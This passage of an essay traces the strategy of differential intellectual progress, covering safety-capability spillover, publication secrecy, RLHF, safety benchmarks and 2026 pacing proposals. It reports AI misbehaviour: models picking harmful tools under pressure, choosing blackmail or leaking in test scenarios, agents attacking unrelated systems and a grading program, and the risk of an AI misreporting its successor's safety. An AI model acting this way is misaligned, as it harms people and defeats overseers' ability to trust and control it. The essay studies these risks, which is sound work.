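The term *kS* is the total capability work that the safety researchers will have done by the time they finish. Spillover has the same effect as shrinking the capability task by that amount. With 20 safety researchers, the safety work is finished first if *k* is below about 0.83.

| Spillover (*k*) | Years to safety | Years to capability | Finishes first | Safety staff needed to win |
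|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 40 | Safety | 16 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 33 | Safety | 18 |
| 1 | 30 | 29 | Capability | 22 |
| 2 | 30 | 22 | Capability | 38 |
| 3 | 30 | 18 | Capability | 151 |
| 4 | 30 | 15 | Capability | No number is enough |

Even at *k* = 1, where every hour of safety research is also an hour of capability research, adding two safety researchers is enough for the safety work to finish first. They bring both completion dates closer, but move the safety date more. Hiring stops working only when *k* is above about 3.3, because 600 researcher-years of safety work would then also complete all 2,000 researcher-years of capability work.

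Wei Dai was describing a safety field too small to finish its work before capability researchers finish theirs. With ten safety researchers and *k* = 1, safety takes 60 years and capability takes 33. Capability would take 40 years if the ten did nothing. Their work therefore removes almost seven years in which emulation, enhancement or a change of government policy might have helped, and it achieves nothing unless partial safety is valuable.

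The order of the work also matters. Suppose that 400 of the 600 researcher-years are ethics, with no spillover, and 200 are decision theory, with a spillover of 1. After 30 years, safety is finished and capability is 85% complete, whichever subject the 20 researchers took first. But after 20 years, capability is 50% complete if they started with ethics and 60% if they started with decision theory. Leaving decision theory until last is safer if the project might fail halfway. This assumes that the two subjects can be separated, which Nesov denied.

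Kapelko (2026), in *A Pigouvian Matchmaker Mechanism for De-escalating the AGI Race*, describes a much more elaborate model that also has a limit beyond which extra effort is useless. In it, a regulator helps rival AI companies share computers and data, charges a fee for each deal and puts the money into a fund for safety research. Some of the money advances capability instead. If the share that does so is small enough, the fund eventually removes the conditions in which companies race even though they expect to lose by it. Above a critical share, more deals make things worse, because each speeds up capability more than safety. Kapelko concludes that the regulator's main difficulty at the start would be finding research that doesn't speed up the race, rather than finding money.

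### What to publish and what to keep private

One way to reduce spillover is to keep safety results private, since capability researchers can't use results they don't know about. In his 2012 proposal for a document on open problems, Muehlhauser wrote that much of the technical agenda should stay secret, for the same reason one might keep the DNA of an artificial supervirus secret. He considered other parts safe enough to explain to a broad research community.

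Muehlhauser had already compared AI with virology in *So You Want to Save the World*, citing a scientist whose altered virus was said to be able to kill half of humanity. He wrote that the decision had been not to publish. The American advisers who had opposed full publication then changed their minds within months, and the paper appeared in 2012.

The institute decided case by case what to publish. When a reader asked why a group that wanted collaborators should keep any secrets, Muehlhauser replied that he was about to meet Yudkowsky and a few others to decide whether to publish one particular result. Another reader suggested a general rule of discussing values in public, where many opinions help, and keeping quiet about how to make an AI good at achieving its goals. This is close to Wei Dai's division between ethics and decision theory.

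Another proposal was to publish guidelines telling AI researchers which work was relevant to friendliness. Its author thought this would require someone who understood every major area of AI research well enough to judge it. Listing the most dangerous areas might also be dangerous in itself, the author thought, so it might be better to leave those areas out of the guidelines.

One critic of secrecy argued that the worst outcome was for an organisation with dubious values to get far ahead of everyone else, which is more likely when groups hide their work. Another accused the institute of using dangerous knowledge as an excuse for having published so little. Outsiders had no way to check that accusation, which was a real problem for an organisation trying to become more credible. Wei Dai thought that secrets were very hard to keep and that secret research would lose much of its benefit. Nesov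 expected to need secrecy eventually, but in 2012 he thought the community was too weak to close itself off and its ideas too feeble to be dangerous.

In one example using the model, secrecy reduces *k* from 1 to 0.2, but the 20 safety researchers get less done because they cannot discuss their work. If they accomplish as much as 16 did in the open, safety takes 37.5 years and capability slightly longer, so safety finishes first, which it did not do without secrecy. If they accomplish only as much as 15, capability finishes first. In this example, secrecy is worthwhile only if it reduces the researchers' output by no more than about a fifth.

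MIRI began keeping its results private by default in 2018, but this probably made little difference in the case of decision theory, because the neural networks that companies went on to build use almost nothing from that research. Wei Dai was therefore too worried that work on decision theory would advance AI capability. This would not have reassured Nesov, however, because the same work has also been of little direct use in making those networks safe.

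### The dispute over human feedback

A much more practical kind of safety research did more to advance AI capability. In 2017 Paul Christiano, who had joined the AI company OpenAI, began working on training AI systems from human feedback. People compare a system's answers, a second program learns to predict which answers they will prefer, and developers train the system to produce answers that this program rates highly. The method can train a system to refuse dangerous requests, but it also makes the system more helpful. OpenAI used the method for ChatGPT, the chatbot it released in November 2022.

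Christiano (2023) defended developing reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*. He argued that more ambitious safety methods, such as having AI systems help people judge answers that are too hard to judge alone, use many of the same parts as RLHF. He also argued that researchers learn more about how a simple method fails by building it than by arguing about it. He thought that a safety community that avoided every problem whose solution would make AI more useful would never learn to put its ideas into practice.

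He considered the harm small. Training a system to imitate good answers works nearly as well, and commercial developers would have turned to human feedback anyway as it became more valuable. Holding it back might have slowed progress at first but made it more abrupt later, when people discovered how capable the systems already were. He guessed that his work on human feedback and early language models from 2017 to 2020 had sped up AI progress by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI perhaps a few days closer.

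Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, thought the effect was far larger. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for capability research as about $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He attributed most of its success to training on human feedback, which he saw as almost the only substantial difference between it and GPT-3. He also doubted that others would have done the same work soon. Apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded, no other capability-focused laboratory had set up this kind of training.

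Christiano replied that ChatGPT succeeded because OpenAI had designed it for conversation and made it easy for anyone to try, at a time when few people realised how good language models had become. He said a version trained on examples of good dialogue would have had much the same effect. He also thought Habryka's method of assigning credit would give absurd totals. Google's decisions, Microsoft's investment and the design of the underlying networks also mattered, and crediting each on the same scale would account for far more investment than there was.

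A commenter on Christiano's post objected that if other people would have developed the method anyway, Christiano's work did little harm but also little good. Christiano answered that doing something earlier and differently matters, and that one has to weigh the good effects against the bad. This is reasonable, but it means he cannot dismiss the harm just by saying that the method was inevitable.

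Even his own low estimate implies a large spillover per person. If 5,000 people were then working on capability, three days of their work equals about 41 researcher-years, and he would have contributed that much in at most four years. This makes *k* about 10, although part of the effect came from his work on language models rather than human feedback. Muehlhauser's argument from the small size of a non-profit therefore fails if a few people solve a problem that is holding back the whole field.

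Forecasting may have had an even greater effect. Dario Amodei, who had been Christiano's manager at OpenAI, later confirmed a colleague's recollection that the company's work on scaling began in the safety team he had started there. The work showed that language models improve predictably with more data and computing power. The team thought forecasting AI trends would help people take safety seriously, but the results also gave companies a reason to spend far more on large models. Forecasting was one of the strategic problems on Muehlhauser's list, and in 2013 Wei Dai had seen no apparent downside to encouraging strategy research.

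Spillover also has an advantage that the model leaves out. Companies readily adopt a safety method that improves their products, but someone has to persuade or force them to adopt one that makes their products worse. Some safety researchers have argued for looking for methods that improve both safety and capability, since companies will advance capability in any case. This is a good argument for making such methods available once they exist, but a weaker one for inventing them early, because the capability gain may arrive years before anyone has solved the harder safety problems.

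### Safety tests and capability tests

The arguments over human feedback rely on guesses about what would have happened otherwise. Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, looked for more systematic evidence in benchmarks, the standard tests researchers use to compare AI models. They took 27 models trained only to predict text and 26 further trained as assistants, and gave each a single capability score based on 12 tests of knowledge, reasoning and mathematics. For the assistants, this score accounted for about 71% of the variation in the test results.

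They then checked whether models with higher capability scores also ranked higher on safety tests. A correlation of 100% means that the two rankings are identical, and a negative one means that more capable models tend to be less safe on that test. These are some of the results for the assistants:

| What the safety test measures | Benchmark | Correlation with capability |
|---|---|---|
| Recognising everyday moral considerations | ETHICS | 82% |
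| Avoiding common misconceptions | TruthfulQA | 81% |
| Giving answers that people prefer | MT-Bench | 79% |
| Resisting human-written tricks for getting harmful answers | Human Jailbreaks | −31% |
| Not just repeating the user's opinion | Sycophancy | −67% |
| Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | WMDP | −88% |

The average correlation between two capability tests was 67.5%, so the safety tests at the top of the table were at least as strongly correlated with capability as capability tests were with each other. Ren and colleagues found this kind of overlap in around half of the safety benchmarks. A company could improve its score on those benchmarks by training a larger model and then present the result as progress in safety, which Ren and colleagues called "safetywashing".

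They also found that people could not reliably predict the overlap by reasoning about it. For example, two common measures of whether a model's confidence matches its accuracy sound almost interchangeable, but one had a 95.5% correlation with accuracy and the other 20.1%. This suggests that sorting research topics into safe and dangerous ones just by thinking about them, as Wei Dai does, may be unreliable.

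However, these correlations show only that more capable models do better on some safety tests, whereas *k* is the effect of safety research on capability. The high result for ETHICS, for example, means that models learn about ordinary morality as they learn about everything else, not that moral philosophy helps anyone build a more powerful AI. The correlations do give indirect evidence about *k*, because if a test score closely follows capability, a researcher who tries to raise it may end up doing capability research. Kapelko uses the same kind of correlation to represent the share of safety funding that advances capability, but a correlation between test scores cannot show how money is spent.

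The models in this study are now several generations old. In a newer test, *PropensityBench*, Sehwag, Shabihi and colleagues (2025) gave models a task that either of two tools could complete, one safe and one harmful. The safe tool kept returning errors, while the researchers added pressures such as a shortage of time or money. How often a model chose the harmful tool did not depend much on its capability. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, one of the most capable, scored 79% for choosing harmful tools under pressure. The score for OpenAI's o4-mini rose from 15.8% to 59.3% when the researchers gave the harmful tools innocent names but kept the warnings about their consequences.

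In *Safety, or Just Capability?*, Wang, Han and colleagues (2026) tested up to 22 models from 2024 and 2025. Models that scored higher on knowledge tests did better at practical tasks (a correlation of +0.60), but were also more likely to choose blackmail or leak information in fictional scenarios (a correlation of −0.44 between knowledge scores and safe behaviour). When the researchers added newer models, for a total of 40, the correlation with safe behaviour shrank to −0.16, though the change could be due to chance. Models from different developers often differed in safety even when their knowledge scores were similar.

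That last result is encouraging for differential intellectual progress, because it suggests that developers' choices can affect safety separately from capability. It does not show which choices made the difference, or whether the research behind them also advanced capability. The tests are also unreliable. On the usual measure for one of them, a program that labelled everything "unsafe" would have scored higher than five of 21 real models.

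Safety may not be a single property. *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure* (2026) compares 56 benchmarks and finds that capability tests with the same label rank models similarly, while safety tests with the same label often do not. If safety is several properties, each may have its own spillover, and an average value of *k* would be a poor guide to which research to fund.

The shortage of safety research may matter more than its spillover. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), safety papers at the research conferences it covers grew from 34 in 2020, or 0.5% of the total, to 1,282 in 2025, or 6.4%, which is about seven for every 100 other papers. The comparison is rough, because many of the other papers are not about capability and companies keep much of their research private. But seven per 100 is far below the 30 that the model requires for safety even without spillover. At seven per 100,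 a spillover of 1 would bring capability only about 6% closer.

AI systems that do research could change both the ratio of safety to capability research and the spillover between them. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (2026) points out that these systems could speed up both kinds of research, but that safety may be harder to accelerate because it is harder to measure. Automated researchers make the fastest progress when a computer can score each attempt. If they pursue safety by trying to raise benchmark scores, they may do best on tests that a more capable model would pass anyway.

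## What became of the strategy after 2013

In 2015 Muehlhauser left MIRI for GiveWell, whose co-founder Karnofsky had criticised the institute at length three years earlier, and Nate Soares replaced him as executive director. After that, other writers adapted the idea of differential intellectual progress, mostly under Bostrom's older name for it rather than the institute's. MIRI put most of its effort into technical research and eventually concluded that it was very unlikely to succeed in time.

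### Hardware progress in Bostrom's *Superintelligence*

Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* brought the argument to far more readers than the institute had reached. He kept his own term, differential technological development, but now applied it mainly to Muehlhauser and Salamon's problem of finding a way to control a superintelligence before anyone built one. He also put more weight on having time to prepare. In 2002 he had wanted superintelligence early because it would reduce other dangers. By 2014 he thought that some more years without it posed little danger compared with the transition itself.

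Bostrom even thought that faster progress in computer hardware was probably bad on balance, although faster computers help almost everyone. *Superintelligence 27*, a post for an online reading group on the book, summarises his reasons. Better hardware brings machine intelligence sooner and lets people build it by brute force, with less understanding of what they are making. If a lot of spare computing power is available when the first such machine works, the intelligence explosion will be faster, which leaves less time to respond and gives small, careless projects a better chance. Bostrom acknowledged that hardware had made the internet possible, and with it much of the discussion of AI risk, but he thought existing computers were already good enough for that.

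He granted that people who care only about those now alive might prefer speed, since most of them will die within a century unless advanced technology saves them. The reading-group post argues that this preference should weaken once there is a modest chance of greatly extending life by other means, because people would then have much more to lose in a catastrophe.

The post also reports an objection from Kenzi Amodei to the assumption that waiting is fairly safe. Nobody has seen any sign of alien civilisations, so something may usually stop a species before it spreads through space. A hostile superintelligence is unlikely to be that obstacle, because it would probably spread through space too and be just as visible. If the obstacle lies in humanity's future, it is more likely to be some other danger that comes before AI. The argument is ingenious but very speculative, since the obstacle may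 just as well lie in the past, for example in the origin of life.

Bostrom's point about brute force has held up well. Companies built today's leading systems largely by training neural networks with more and more computing power, without fully understanding how the resulting systems work. Forethought estimates that the computation used in notable training runs has grown about 4.5-fold a year since 2010.

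### Later versions of the idea

Brian Tomasik, a writer concerned mainly with reducing suffering, kept the institute's phrase in his essay "Differential Intellectual Progress as a Positive-Sum Project". He supported MIRI's work but wanted to advance much more than technical safety research, including social science, philosophical reflection and institutions that help people cooperate. He argued that people with very different values all gain if society becomes wiser before it becomes more powerful. Making wisdom the goal makes the strategy easier to agree on but progress harder to recognise, because nobody can judge whether society has become wise enough as confidently as a mathematician can tell whether a theorem has a proof.

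Christiano used the idea as a criterion for funding. In *AI alignment topics*, an undated list of projects he hoped to fund, he asked for "differential progress, which advances AI alignment more than it advances AI in general". He used "alignment", the term that largely replaced "Friendly AI", to mean building AI systems that reliably advance human interests. Unlike Muehlhauser, he did not require alignment research to come first.

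That comparison needs a common unit, such as the share of each task completed. In the earlier model with invented numbers, a researcher-year of safety work completes 1/600 of the safety task and *k*/2,000 of the capability task, where *k* is the spillover. By that measure, safety gains more than capability whenever *k* is below about 3.3, which is also the point beyond which hiring safety researchers can no longer win the race. Christiano's rule is therefore sensible, but a funder applying it would have to know how much work remains on each side.

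Some of the problems on Christiano's list come directly from the institute's. One is whether anyone could find a reasonable approximation to what a human wants, even with unlimited time and perfect knowledge of human behaviour. Others concern systems that learn. One of these is how to train an AI to give an overseer the information needed to evaluate it.

Jonas Sandbrink and four colleagues, including Anders Sandberg, adapted Bostrom's proposal for governments and research funders in a 2022 paper on "differential technology development". They wanted funders to consider a portfolio of technologies and influence their relative timing. A funder can delay risky technologies, and can also advance technologies that make them safer, defend against them, or replace them. Their main precedent was climate policy, where governments promoted low-emission energy as a substitute for fossil fuels. The precedent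 is encouraging, but it is much less clear what could replace a highly capable AI than what could replace a coal plant.

In 2023 Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, renamed the idea "d/acc", for defensive (or decentralised, or differential) acceleration, in contrast to the "effective accelerationists" who wanted to speed up technology in general. He wanted faster progress in technologies such as vaccines, air filtering, secure software and tools for checking information. He worried about concentrated power as well as AI, so he preferred defences that do not need a central authority. In 2025 he added a possible emergency measure, making it technically possible to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two.

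Sandbrink's group and Buterin both returned to focusing on technologies in the ordinary sense, which Muehlhauser and Salamon had thought was not enough. Muehlhauser and Salamon used the wider term "differential intellectual progress" to include decision theory and the philosophy of value, which play little part in either later proposal.

### AI systems as safety researchers

The largest change to the idea is in who is expected to do the research. In 2012 the institute hoped that enhanced or emulated people might take over the harder problems. By 2025 many writers expected AI systems to do so, and the strategic question became how to direct those systems' work.

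Forethought argues that AI labour will speed up some fields much more than others. Fields that advance by reasoning or simulation, such as mathematics and computer science, should gain more than fields that depend on slow experiments. It expects people's own decisions to hardly speed up. Forethought compares a tenfold acceleration of technology to a century of normal change in which everyone is awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. It recommends building AI tools for forecasting, negotiation and advice now, and starting early on institutions that take years to set up.

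Technical safety research includes questions that a computer cannot score, even though it might seem to be on the fast side of this division. In a 2025 essay, "AI for AI safety", Carlsmith proposed aiming for a period when AI systems can greatly improve safety but cannot yet take control from people. He thought developers might have to restrain capability to stay in that period long enough.

*Against racing to AGI* (2025) makes the same point with arithmetic. If companies develop AI twice as fast, each generation of systems is replaced in half the time, so researchers have half as long to use it for safety work before something more dangerous arrives. Competition also gives companies a reason to assign more of their people and AI systems to capabilities work.

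These proposals relax the sixth step of the 2012 argument, which was that safety research had to be ready before the first superhuman AI. Under them, the research must still be ready before an AI that people cannot stop, but AI systems of roughly human ability would do much of the work before then. The proposals depend mainly on whether people can check that work. An AI could wrongly report that its successor is safe, by mistake or deliberately, and if people could easily tell, they would already have solved a good part of the problem.

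### MIRI's research from 2013 to 2020

MIRI's best-known mathematical result is "logical induction," which Scott Garrabrant and colleagues published in a 2016 paper. It continued the work on probabilities in mathematics that Muehlhauser had described in 2013. Logical induction is a method for assigning probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The method, which is far too slow for practical use, works like a betting market in which no gambler with a reasonably fast strategy can win unlimited money while risking only a limited amount. For a distant digit of π, for example, it learns to give each of the ten possibilities a probability of about 10%.

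Another result put Löb's theorem, the obstacle to trusting a successor, to use. MIRI's *December 2020 Newsletter* (2020) lists the paper, by Andrew Critch, which concerns programs that can read each other's code. Suppose two such programs must each decide whether to cooperate, and each will do so if it can prove that the other will. If there were a proof that both cooperate, both would find it and cooperate, so the statement would be true. By Löb's theorem, a statement with this property has a proof, so the programs cooperate rather than wait for each other forever. Critch extended the theorem to programs that can search only for proofs of limited length, as any real program must.

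In 2017 MIRI moved most of its effort to a new programme to find a basis for AI other than the gradual training of neural networks, so that people could understand the resulting system and give it the right goals. From 2018 it kept most of the results secret by default, partly so that researchers could follow an idea without first deciding whether it was safe to publish. MIRI had planned to hire about ten more research staff in two years and hired eight, with a ninth due to start soon (MIRI 2019).

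In MIRI's *2020 Updates and Strategy* (2020), Soares wrote that the programme had "largely failed", meaning that neither he nor Yudkowsky had enough hope left to keep it as their main project. He did not know whether the cause was poor execution, the difficulty of the subject or a flaw in the theory. Because the research was secret, outsiders could not determine the cause either, so the rest of the field learned much less from the failure than it could have.

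Lack of money did not obviously constrain the strategy. MIRI spent slightly more than $7.4 million in 2020 and received $4.38 million in donations that year from Open Philanthropy, one of its largest donors, which had grown out of GiveWell. In 2012 Karnofsky had recommended against supporting the institute, but by 2020 he was helping to run Open Philanthropy.

Soares gave the pace of the work as one reason for stopping, since "the field of AI alignment is working under a deadline". The experience of 2017 to 2020 counts against the hope that a small, well-chosen team could finish first. It does not refute Muehlhauser's guess of 50 to 150 years without a race, because three years is a short time and there was a race.

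Some of MIRI's public work in 2020 also questioned its older assumptions. In "An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions", Abram Demski argued against the standard way of modelling an agent's preferences, which Muehlhauser had favoured for AI. Stuart Armstrong wrote about what an AI should do when it meets situations unlike those it was trained on and its concepts no longer fit. This is a broader form of the problem de Blanc had studied using the example of a corridor with four places.

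### The turn to policy and an international halt

In a January 2024 strategy update, MIRI announced that policy and communication would probably take priority over research. Its main objective was an international agreement to stop progress towards AI more intelligent than humans until people understood such systems far better and could keep them away from malicious or careless users. If governments would not agree, MIRI wanted them at least to build an "off switch", meaning the laws and equipment needed to stop a dangerous project or the whole field later.

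According to the same update, Yudkowsky and the Atkinses founded the institute in 2000 to build superhuman AI as fast as possible, because they assumed that a more intelligent being would also be more moral. Yudkowsky decided that this was completely wrong, and around 2003 the institute changed its focus to safety. It now favours stopping AI development.

MIRI gave several reasons for the latest change, and each revises something the institute had believed in 2012:

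- "Our hope in anyone finding technical solutions in time has declined." The 2012 strategy relied mainly on speeding up safety research. MIRI no longer thought that this could be enough without a delay.
- OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 were more impressive than some of the staff had expected. This made it more plausible to them that people could build a dangerous AGI with few or no further advances in algorithms. In 2012 Muehlhauser and Salamon had declined to name a date. In a poll in late 2023, MIRI's researchers gave a median of nine years to AGI and a mean of 14.6, which one estimate of 52 years had raised.
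- Policymakers and the public took the danger more seriously than MIRI had expected. An article in which Yudkowsky called for a worldwide moratorium was the most visited page on *Time*'s website for a week, and the majority leader of the US Senate opened a meeting by asking those present how likely they thought a catastrophe was. In 2012 Muehlhauser had doubted that a halt could overcome economic and military incentives.

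The third change is the least secure. A senator's interest in the danger does not remove an incentive to race. MIRI thought policy work was "very unlikely to save us", but chose it because every other plan it knew of looked worse.

MIRI kept the core of the 2012 argument and still expected that an AI with the wrong goals would be fatal and that there would be no second chance. Strictly speaking, it also kept to differential intellectual progress, since slowing dangerous research had always been half of the strategy. But it had given up on speeding up safety research enough to finish first, and now wanted to stop the dangerous research.

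The update includes a dissent from a staff member who thought MIRI was better at research than at politics. This person wanted more technical work that could support safety standards, and expected that influencing AI companies would achieve more in the next one to three years than pushing for major regulation. A reader was harsher, predicting that MIRI would fail to influence politics and would discourage people from doing technical research.

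MIRI later made its proposal more specific. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* (2025), a paper from its governance researchers, compares a coordinated halt with an American national AI project, light regulation, and a standoff in which countries threaten to sabotage each other's projects. It favours building the ability to halt AI development and then halting it. MIRI has also supported human enhancement as a way to use the time a halt would provide.

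### How much effort goes into safety

In 2012 Muehlhauser had no figures for the balance between safety and capability. A few now exist, though none measures it well.

The best count of people comes from Stephen McAleese, who listed organisations that work on AI safety and estimated the full-time staff at each. In a 2025 LessWrong post, he estimated that about 600 people worked in technical research and 500 in other work, such as policy, up from 300 and 100 in 2022. Muehlhauser had counted about eight researchers in 2012 at his own institute and in Oxford, so the field has grown a lot. McAleese's count depends on what he classes as safety work, and it misses people whose employers do not describe their work that way.

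A second kind of figure measures computing power. In September 2026, Anthropic published *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*, which covers how much of its research AI systems carry out, how well people oversee them, and how it divides its computing power. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026) reports that in the week of 13 to 20 July, about 6% of Anthropic's computing power for AI research and development went to safety, and about 12% went to research that AI systems were driving.

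If everything outside safety counted as capability research, this would be about six units of safety for every 100 of capability. The share of safety papers at research conferences gave a similar figure, seven per 100, and the model with invented numbers required 30. The two real figures agree partly by luck, because they measure different things. Anthropic's covers one company for one week, and Anthropic itself decided what counted as safety. It may also understate the safety effort, because studying a finished model can take much less computing power than training a new one. But Anthropic presents itself as unusually concerned with safety, so the share at some other companies may well be lower.

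Spending on both AI safety and AI capabilities has grown very fast. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You), a note from the research group Epoch AI, reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. If half of that quarter's spending was for research, and safety received 6% of the research spending, the safety share would be about $300 million, or about 40 times what MIRI spent on everything in 2020. The one-half figure is a guess, but the amount would be large even if the true fraction were much smaller. If safety's share stays at 6% while the total grows rapidly, the amount of safety research increases greatly each year, but the balance between safety and capabilities doesn't improve.

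### Proposals to limit the pace in 2026

In 2012 Muehlhauser knew of no group campaigning to regulate or ban AGI. By late 2026 the heads of leading AI companies were publicly discussing how to slow down.

By 2026 Dario Amodei, who had questioned Yudkowsky about safe design in the 2013 conversation, was chief executive of Anthropic. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published that September, he called for slower progress in capability "so that risk prevention has time to keep up" (Amodei 2026). His first reason was that AI had been advancing drastically faster since about that summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. His second was that a large group of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems unrelated to their task and had tried to break into the program that was grading them.

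Amodei thought that a pause would have made little sense in 2023, because models were too weak for researchers to learn much about the dangers from them. He compared studying them to learning human psychology from bacteria. Wang and Karnofsky had told the institute something similar in 2012. But Amodei drew the opposite conclusion about 2026. Because current models are capable enough to misbehave in informative ways, he believed that an extra year or two of research could greatly reduce the risk. On this view, the best time to slow down is after there is something to study but before the models are too dangerous. But companies then have the most money at stake, and nobody knows exactly when models will become too dangerous.

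His plan had three steps. Outside evaluators would work inside each company with access like an employee's, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and governments would then seek agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed to the first step immediately. In November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposed legislation that would include speed limits to prevent AI from fully taking over its own improvement. He still called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable", because authoritarian states might get ahead, because AI has great benefits, and because he believes people can build it safely. MIRI disagrees most strongly with the last reason.

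Anthropic itself did not obviously slow down. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, examined how much AI was speeding up the company's research. ABC News' *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (2026) summarized the finding as development about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR disclosed that Anthropic had removed from the published version most of the evidence METR found most informative. Anthropic said the details could help other developers go faster. That may well be true, and it is a form of the institute's old argument for secrecy, but removing the evidence leaves the public unable to check whether a company is keeping to a pace.

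Some critics object to companies setting the pace at all. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agreed that a commercial race makes the risks worse, but pointed out that Amodei's company, Anthropic, was winning it and preparing to sell shares to the public. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thought Anthropic's attempt to lead on safety also encourages others to race towards superintelligence, which is a bad tradeoff if even the best current safety practices are inadequate.

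A more detailed proposal, *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Larsen and Dean, 2026), would have companies move computing power away from capability research. Companies would first record every job that runs on their chips, sort the jobs into capability and other work, and publish the totals after an independent audit. The figures below are Larsen and Dean's illustration, not data from a real company. They leave out customer use that the company also trains on, which accounts for the missing 1% or 2%.

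| Use of computing power | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capability research | 64% | 19% |
| Other research, such as safety | 4% | 11% |
| Serving customers | 19% | 51% |
| Checking for misuse | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Safety and other non-capability research would rise from about 6 units per 100 units of capability research to about 58. Most of this change comes from cutting capability research. Most of what is cut goes to customers, so the proposal would cost a company less than a halt. Larsen and Dean count any work that advances capability as capability research, even if it also helps safety, so a company could not avoid the limit by advancing capability through safety work. They roughly estimate that a cap of 15% from January 2027 would delay an intelligence explosion by a year. They do not think this would be enough to prevent AI from taking over, and want governments to use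 the year to agree on something more lasting, such as MIRI's proposed treaty.

In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), the economist Li Gan models where the computing power for safety research should come from. In the model, taking it from customers leaves the dates of new capabilities unchanged, whereas taking it from capability research delays them. If the chance of catastrophe at full speed is 75%, moving customers' computing power to safety early reduces it to 51%. If the chance is 25%, it falls to 14%. The best rule that also cut capability research did less than one percentage point better. This suggests that companies could get most of the benefit without slowing down, but only if safety research is as productive as the model assumes.

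*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026) is mainly about that uncertainty. Extra time is valuable only if safety research produces protection during it, and nobody knows how much it would produce. One extreme policy in the paper is very close to the institute's original idea. A company first devotes all its computing power to safety, then follows the development path it would have taken without the delay. Since it will own more chips by then, the same development takes a smaller share of them, and the company can keep using the rest for safety research.

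Companies have also discussed limits on the models themselves. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed limits based partly on loss, a measure of how badly a newly trained model predicts text, which is lower in more capable models. Each company would promise not to train models with a loss below a certain level until it could understand and monitor its systems well enough. This rule would put differential intellectual progress into practice by requiring enough progress on safety before each increase in capability.

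Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, welcomed the proposal on Anthropic's behalf and published the company's figures, but warned that a limit based on loss has drawbacks. Loss does not reflect the second stage of training, in which models learn to solve problems and write code, so a company could make its models much more useful, and more dangerous, without coming any closer to the limit.

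Limits on computing power have a different weakness. Like Berglas's proposed hardware freeze, they gradually become less effective as algorithms improve. Forethought estimates that the computation needed to train a model of a given ability falls about threefold a year. At that rate, a model that just exceeds a fixed limit today could be trained with about a tenth of the limit in two years, so regulators would have to keep lowering it.

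Governments have gone less far. On 29 September 2026, six American companies signed a White House accord on AI that contains only voluntary commitments (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026, *AISN #83*). *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) summed up its terms as "press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". *AISN #83* also describes Team Human, a new public campaign for an international agreement to slow AI down.

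Amodei wants legally binding limits on pace, but his November proposal is only an early outline of a law. Mowshowitz reports that the law would mainly set a minimum that American states could exceed, and that companies that complied with it would still be liable for harm caused by their negligence.

### Whether the strategy failed

The strategy has not succeeded by its own standard. Muehlhauser and Salamon wanted safety research to outpace capability research, but every available figure shows it far behind. The institute gave up hope of finishing the technical work in time, and the head of a company that takes the danger seriously wants to slow down because prevention has not kept up. The outcome could still change because nobody has yet built an AI that people cannot stop.

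The institute may even have sped up the development of artificial general intelligence (AGI). In February 2023 Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, wrote that Yudkowsky had "done more to accelerate AGI than anyone else". He said that Yudkowsky had interested many people in AGI, had helped the AI company DeepMind find funding, and had been critical in the decision to start OpenAI. Altman may have been partly teasing, but a reader of Muehlhauser's 2012 guide had warned that publicity about the danger could speed up AGI development.

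A more favourable reading is that eight researchers could never have outpaced an industry, and that their main achievement was to start a field. About 1,100 people now work in it, companies spend large sums on it, and leaders of AI companies are proposing limits on the pace of AI development that almost nobody would have discussed in 2012. Many of the people behind these changes read the institute's writing or Bostrom's book, or learned the arguments from someone who had.

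How much credit the institute deserves for this depends on what would have happened otherwise. Companies whose agents break into other people's computers would have hired safety researchers anyway, as they hire security staff. The institute probably made the work start about a decade earlier and directed some of it at systems more capable than any that existed. MIRI does not claim even this as a success. In its 2024 update, it wrote that the field was mostly working on topics that did not address the main difficulties, or on approaches that assumed those difficulties did not exist.
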